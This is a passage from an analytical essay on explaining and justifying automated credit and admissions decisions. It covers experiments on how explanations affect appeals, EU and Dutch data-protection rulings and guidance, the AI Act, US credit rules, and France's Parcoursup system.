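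The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant for some questions, including those about gender bias and overall ethics. Still, the experiment shows that true details can mislead. A complete listing of this model would fit on one line and show any reader what was wrong, but the participants received a great deal of other information instead.

But more detail does not always increase trust. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, gave 929 people a low, balanced or high level of transparency about AI systems that allocate resources. They expected the balanced level to do best, but found evidence against any overall effect of transparency. Fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system depended most on whether the outcome was favourable. The two experiments are compatible because Correll and colleagues deliberately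 chose details that would impress people.

An explanation that mentions a stand-in for a protected characteristic can also fail to alert people to bias. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations led people to accept biased decisions whether or not they noticed the bias. Telling them how the stand-in was linked to the protected characteristic helped. In the town where the manager flagged streets because of who lives there, the bank would therefore have to tell applicants both that their postcode counted and that most people in the flagged streets belong to one ethnic minority.

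### Acceptance and warrant

Most of these experiments measure *acceptance*, or whether people trust a decision, think it fair or decide not to appeal. They do not measure *warrant*, or whether people have good enough reason to accept the decision. An explanation that lowers appeals is useful if it reassures people whose cases the court decided correctly, but it may also stop people from getting a wrong decision corrected.

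Procedures, like explanations, can have this effect. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found that people thought sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions were less fair when made by an algorithm than when made by a human. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, although among Black liberals it only narrowed. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process seem legitimate.

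Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are wrong. Without an explanation, half of the applicants appeal, whether or not the bank was right. The bank then tries two explanations:

| Explanation | Appeals against the 900 correct refusals | Appeals against the 100 wrong refusals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 500 |
| A | 270 (30%) | 30 (30%) | 300 |
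| B | 225 (25%) | 75 (75%) | 300 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by 40%, so a study that counted only appeals would rate them equally. But A makes everyone less likely to appeal, so 20 people who would have challenged a wrong refusal no longer do, while B helps people tell whether they have a case. The useful measure is the difference between the two percentages, which is zero for A and 50 points for B. The average intention to appeal in the Dublin study cannot show whether the court's explanations were more like A or B.

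To find out whether explanations help people contest the right decisions, researchers have to explain both correct and incorrect decisions and see which ones people contest. Participants could play loan applicants and receive a file with their payslips, payment history and address, because a real applicant knows things about herself that the bank may have got wrong. Every application would be refused, since Esch and colleagues found that the outcome strongly affects how people judge a system. Half of the refusals would be correct, and the other half would contain an error, such as a missed payment that never happened or the use of a postcode, which the bank's own rules forbid.

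The researchers would then randomly assign each participant a placebo, a causal explanation, a counterfactual, a justification or no explanation. An appeal should cost participants a little of their payment and earn them a larger amount if the refusal was wrong, because otherwise they might as well always appeal. The researchers should report results separately for factual errors and bad rules. A causal explanation that mentions two missed payments would alert someone who has missed only one, while a general defence of the bank's threshold would not. The justification might work better for exposing a bad rule. Some explanations should leave out a factor that affected the decision, since real ones often do.

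Earlier experiments have used parts of this design. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) explained both fair and unfair cases, and found that explanations of a single case exposed the difference better than explanations of the whole model. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) found that feature-based explanations changed how fair people thought a system was, and that these views were related to how readily people followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In both experiments, people judged decisions about others. Someone like Ana has more at stake and knows her own circumstances, so she might spot errors those participants would miss, or might appeal against a correct refusal because she needs the money.

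Evaluations of AI in the justice system have not filled this gap. The Nuffield Foundation's evidence review *AI and justice* (2026) found plenty of work on efficiency and task performance but too little on fairness, comprehension and the legitimacy of procedures.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a wrong decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes four levels at which people can contest a decision. At the highest level, the decision violates the decision-maker's own ethical principles, as when a school punishes a student for cheating and she did not cheat. At the next, it violates the decision-maker's standard for acceptable risk of error. The two lower levels concern inaccuracies in the model, and the paper argues that explanations can establish only these, even when people add their own intuitions. If so, even the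 best explanation might do little to help participants contest a refusal at the higher levels. They would need other evidence, such as disagreement among equally accurate models about their case. The experiment could test this by telling one group of wrongly refused applicants that half of the equally accurate models would have approved them.

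## What courts, regulators and working systems require

Legislators and judges have had to decide, without waiting for such an experiment, what a bank must tell someone like Ana. Their statutes and judgments are good evidence of what institutions must supply, and case studies show what they actually supply. Neither can show that the law requires the right thing, because legislators may require too little when lenders have lobbied them, or too much when they have misjudged what an explanation method can do.

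### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, apply to decisions like Ana's. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on her. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or her consent must at least let her request human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her.

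Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71, in the non-binding preamble, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation. It was also unclear who would owe the explanation when a lender buys its scores from an agency. Górski reports that in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that the agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

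The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled whether the right to an explanation exists. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and it argued in court that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

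In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against the agency. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told CK nothing new. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
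- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of the scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. For a simple scoring rule, such a list is close to a complete listing. CK had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this she could demand.

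### What the Court asked for instead of a formula

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her only a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step would not meet this duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court did not forbid such disclosures, but the agency still had to explain the system, however complex it was.

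The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the system used and, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The judgment suggests that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

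This is close to what a counterfactual explanation gives, but the remark leaves the decision to the national court and does not establish that every counterfactual would be enough. A letter that mentioned only Ana's income would not meet the requirement about which data were used, because it would omit her postcode. A letter listing all three changes that would have got her the loan would do much better.

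The words "actually applied" require fidelity. The surrogate that ignores postcodes would not meet this requirement, however often it agrees with the bank's network. In CK's case, the Court held that if the Vienna court confirmed that the unfavourable result differed from the one the agency had given her, the agency had to explain how it had reached the unfavourable one.

CK cannot tell from a letter whether the agency has described its procedure correctly. The Court did not give her the expert's list of other people's scores. It held that if the agency believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the agency must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. So a complete listing may be useful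 to an authority or court that can check it, even if it would not help CK.

The Court wrote that people must be able to understand the "reasons which led to that decision" before they can contest it, but it did not require the agency to defend its rule. Reasons that led to a decision need not be good ones, and CK might learn that her address lowered her score without learning why addresses should count. But the case was about access to information, so the judgment does not imply that lenders may use whatever factors they like.

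European guidelines on automated decisions come closer to requiring a justification. Under a passage Górski quotes, organisations should explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. By this standard, the bank would have to give Ana a reason for using postcodes. The guidelines are not binding law, although the Court cited them on other points.

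### The Dutch draft and the fine for Uber

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the right to an explanation. They call for two kinds of explanation, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Organisations should always offer a general explanation, usually before they decide, of the categories of data they may use and the overall weight of each factor. On request, they should also give a specific explanation of the decision about an individual, covering the person's data, the weight of each factor in that case, the algorithm's steps, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data relates to the outcome.

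This is more detail than the Court of Justice demanded. The bank could easily provide it for Ana by telling her where each of her three points came from, which is almost a mechanistic account of her score. It could not do the same for a large network.

The authority recognises this problem. Its draft ranks models from easy to impossible to explain, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). The easy ones are linear, have few interacting factors and always respond to a factor in the same direction, like a formula that prices a house at 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each square metre. Ana's network would probably count as easy even though it is not linear.

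Opaque models are at the other end, and the authority does not think any current technique explains them sufficiently. Before using one, an organisation would have to work out whether it could meet its duty to explain. Taken literally, this position would keep opaque models out of fully automated decisions with serious effects, which is close to what the House of Lords committee wanted in 2018. For less complex models, the authority accepts counterfactuals and factor weights from SHAP or LIME, but warns that organisations may need to add other information. It cites a study that found none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it.

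The authority also rejects asking a language model to explain itself. A model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9 may add that 3 times 3 is 9. Like Haiku's account of carrying the 1, this justifies the answer without showing how the model produced it.

The draft does little to require justifications. Under the draft, organisations should explain the algorithm's objective, but a bank could meet this by writing that it wants to avoid defaults. From one sample sentence, an applicant would learn that the lender rejected her application and that the amount she asked for had the most significant impact, but not why that amount was too high.

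Even so, a causal explanation can be enough to expose an unlawful decision. PPC Land reports a Finnish case from the draft in which a lender automatically refused a man a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could see the problem without the lender's justification because rules against discrimination already gave him a standard for judging the decision. Ana's case is harder to judge because she would first have to find out whether a bank may use her postcode.

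The authority planned to publish the final guidelines later in 2026, according to the programme entry for *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a workshop it held at the CPDP data protection conference in May.

In August the same authority fined Uber 825 million euros for unlawful automated decisions about drivers. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that Uber's system suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated the accounts of those whose ratings stayed low. The fine was almost 2% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, and Uber has appealed. The National Law Review describes what appears to be the same case without naming the company. It reports that 171 people had complained, that no human assessed the decisions and that the company was not transparent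 enough.

The authority objected to how Uber made these decisions. Their causes seem easy to state, and a company may have good reasons to stop working with a driver who cheats. But a decision can have a correct causal explanation and a plausible justification and still be unlawful because nobody gave the driver a hearing. The courts may still overturn the fine, which does not establish that low ratings are a bad reason to suspend someone.

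### The EU's AI Act and American credit law

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, but Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can require the organisation that made it to explain clearly the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

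The system's role is a causal matter. The "main elements" could be the factors that made the difference, the grounds for the decision, or both. The act does not define "explanation". *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the act also never uses the word "justification", although it requires accountability.

The start date is uncertain too. The act's general start date was originally 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, the requirements for Annex III systems now apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement, so it is unclear whether the postponement covers it. Organisations that want to be safe should treat the right as already in force.

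American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing a loan. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

The commentary separates causes from justifications unusually clearly. A lender must disclose a factor that was a principal reason, such as the commentary's example of a car's age, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so it could tell Ana "postcode" without further explanation.

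Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons are the principal ones. For scoring systems, the methods the commentary accepts include reporting the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

Suppose these rules applied to Ana and her lender used a simple scorecard. The scorecard adds two points for each missed payment and one for a flagged postcode, and subtracts one for each thousand euros of monthly income. The lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more.

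| | Income | Missed payments | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of people who only just passed | −2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Average of all applicants | −3 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.8 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, Ana loses the most points on postcode (0.8) and none on income. Compared with all applicants, she loses the most on missed payments (3), then income (1), with postcode last. A lender that gave two reasons would mention her postcode under the first method but not the second. The same problem of choosing a reference applicant arises with Shapley values, and here the law leaves the choice to the lender.

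In 2024 Colorado passed an act covering important decisions, including those about jobs, housing and loans. It required organisations to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision and how the AI system contributed to it. In 2026 the state replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law requires a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, and lets people correct their data and ask for human review.

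The table sorts what each set of rules requires an organisation to tell the person affected.

| Rules | Full description | Causal explanation | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | No | Yes: the data used and the procedure and principles applied | No, though guidelines ask why the data are pertinent |
| Dutch draft | No, though it asks for the main steps | Yes: factors, weights and intermediate scores | Only the algorithm's objective |
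| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes: the system's role, and perhaps the factors | Unclear |
| US credit rules | No | Yes: the principal reasons | No |
| Colorado's 2026 law | No | Partly: the system's role | No |

The last column is nearly empty, but lenders still have to be able to justify what they do. The GDPR restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, and American law forbids lenders to refuse people because of their race or sex. If a regulator or an applicant sues a bank, it may have to defend its use of postcodes in court, but the rules on explanations do not require it to include that defence in its letter to Ana. Someone who thinks Ana is owed only the causes of the decision could cite these rules as good practice, while someone who thinks she is owed a justification could argue that they leave a gap in the law.

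### The case for justifiable AI in lending

Górski takes the second view. He argues that "justifiable AI" is a better legal standard than explainable AI when a business deals with consumers, using credit scoring as his example. He relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, which is how they defend it. He thinks explanation methods belong to the first and mainly help developers, while an applicant needs a justification that gives the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the decision.

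His best analogy is a judge who asks an expert for an opinion. The judge may nearly always follow experts, but her judgment cannot simply say that an expert has decided. Similarly, a bank that buys a score from an agency should give its own reasons for acting on it.

Górski bases his legal argument on the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18 gives consumers the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how a lender assessed their creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a bank cannot avoid it by having a loan officer approve the result. The same article requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about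 income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Ana's bank would therefore need to show that a postcode provides relevant information about her finances.

He also concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring, because other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. This seems too broad, since other law displaces Article 86 only *to the extent* that it provides that right, and the directive does not cover mortgages. Aisha, whose bank refused her a mortgage because of her recorded debts, might still need Article 86.

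Górski takes the words "significance and effects" to suggest that an explanation must include the legal and social context as well as the system's logic. The phrase could more naturally refer to what the processing means for the applicant, for example that a low score leads to a refusal. The guidelines on explaining why data are pertinent support him better. He also notes that courts have often required less than he wants. An Amsterdam appeal court required only the weights of the factors across all cases, not their weights in the individual case.

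He cites the Berlin data protection authority in support. Following a survey of cases by Metikos and Ausloos, he describes it as the first to require a justification of automated decisions. In 2023 the authority fined a bank 300,000 euros. The bank had automatically refused a credit card to a man with a high income and a good credit record, and had answered his questions only with general information about its scoring. The authority held that the bank should have told him which data and factors it had used and which criteria had led to the refusal. This information is mostly a causal explanation together with the bank's rule. The authority used the German verb *begründen*, which can mean either to give the reasons for a decision or to justify it. So the case is only weak evidence that a regulator has required banks to defend their rules to customers.

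Separating the justification for a decision from how it was reached also has a risk. Górski recounts a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court accepted that a program for predicting reoffending could remain secret where the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. Those reasons might be good, but if the program's score also influenced the judge, they don't fully explain how the judge reached the decision.

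Górski suggests that language models, supported by rules written by experts, could write justifications for lenders from the applicant's file and the output of explanation tools. He acknowledges that such models sometimes invent facts. They would also make it very easy to write a convincing letter citing income and missed payments to someone who lost her loan because of her postcode. The requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" forbids that letter, however persuasive it is. The law would serve Ana best if it required both a true account of the procedure and a defence of it.

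### University admissions in France

Tajouri and colleagues studied a system whose operators gave people explanations when many wanted justifications. They consider a justification successful if the person affected can accept its reasons on reflection.

Their framework draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman. Habermas distinguished several ways an action can be rational. For example, it can be effective, follow shared norms, or rest on arguments that people have tested in open discussion. Perelman held that no argument is compelling in itself, since its success depends on what its audience already accepts. Tajouri and colleagues derive four models from these ideas.

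| Model | What an explanation describes | What a justification argues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How the algorithm works | That the method is scientifically sound |
| Norm-oriented | Which norms the designers followed | That the system or its result complies with a norm, even one the designers never considered |
| Expressive | The designers' motives and values | That the decision reflects values the person shares |
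| Communicative | How the system works, in a dialogue that responds to the person's questions | That the decision is legitimate, in a dialogue in which she can object |

French universities traditionally admitted everyone who had finished secondary school. From 2009 a national system called APB assigned places, and universities often had to draw lots among equally good candidates for crowded subjects such as medicine and law. In December 2017 France's highest administrative court stressed that these lotteries had no legal basis. In 2018 the government replaced APB with Parcoursup, which uses a version of the Gale–Shapley algorithm.

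Students choose up to ten courses without ranking them, and each university ranks its applicants. A course first offers its places to the students at the top of its list. Students with several offers keep one, and the places they give up go to the next students on each list. The aim is a *stable* matching, in which no student and course would both prefer each other to what they have.

Suppose a psychology course ranks a student 310th, and its last place goes to the student ranked 300th. The platform can give her a correct causal explanation of the matching, which is that she would have got a place if ten more people had declined. But she probably wants to know why the course ranked her 310th, and the national algorithm takes that ranking as given. Universities set their own criteria, even varying them between departments. Some rank applicants by hand and others use local algorithms, often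 without telling applicants which.

Tajouri and colleagues find that the system's justifications fail under every model. The education ministry presented the algorithm as technically better and fairer than the old one, while applicants wanted advice about where to apply. The designers pointed out that the system complied with the law. Most rejected applicants did not dispute this, but invoked a different norm, that good students deserve a place on the course they want. Parents complained that everyone was hiding behind the algorithm.

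Dialogue was rare. A single department may receive 500 to 1,000 appeals a year, and universities often answer with standard letters, some generated automatically. About 23,000 further appeals a year go to regional education officials. The head of one psychology department admitted that selecting by grades instead of motivation was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams".

Much of this evidence comes from a 2024 book by Annabelle Allouch and Delphine Espagno-Abadie about people who contested their results, who are more likely than others to be dissatisfied. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called the platform unfair. Tajouri and colleagues favour the communicative model, but they did not test whether applicants who got a real conversation would accept a refusal more readily. Because there are more good applicants than places, some would probably reject any reason a university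 gave.

As in the experiments, whether people accept a reason is a separate question from whether it justifies the decision. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company that rejects applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and claims that it wants to support the local economy. Applicants might accept this reason even if the company's real aim is to exclude poorer people and ethnic minorities. A student may also be wrong to think that her grades entitle her to a particular course. The universities failed to convince the people who complained, but the refusals may still have been right.

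According to Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, regulations forbid universities to select Master's students by grades, but the director of one law programme told them that the programme does so in practice. The platform then tells rejected applicants that their level was "satisfactory", while those admitted were "excellent". One rejected student with a very respectable record had applied for a course for future notaries. She had completed internships in the profession and felt that the university had ignored both these and her career plans. If her course selected by grades, "satisfactory" hid the cause of her rejection, and a true explanation would have given her grounds for an appeal.
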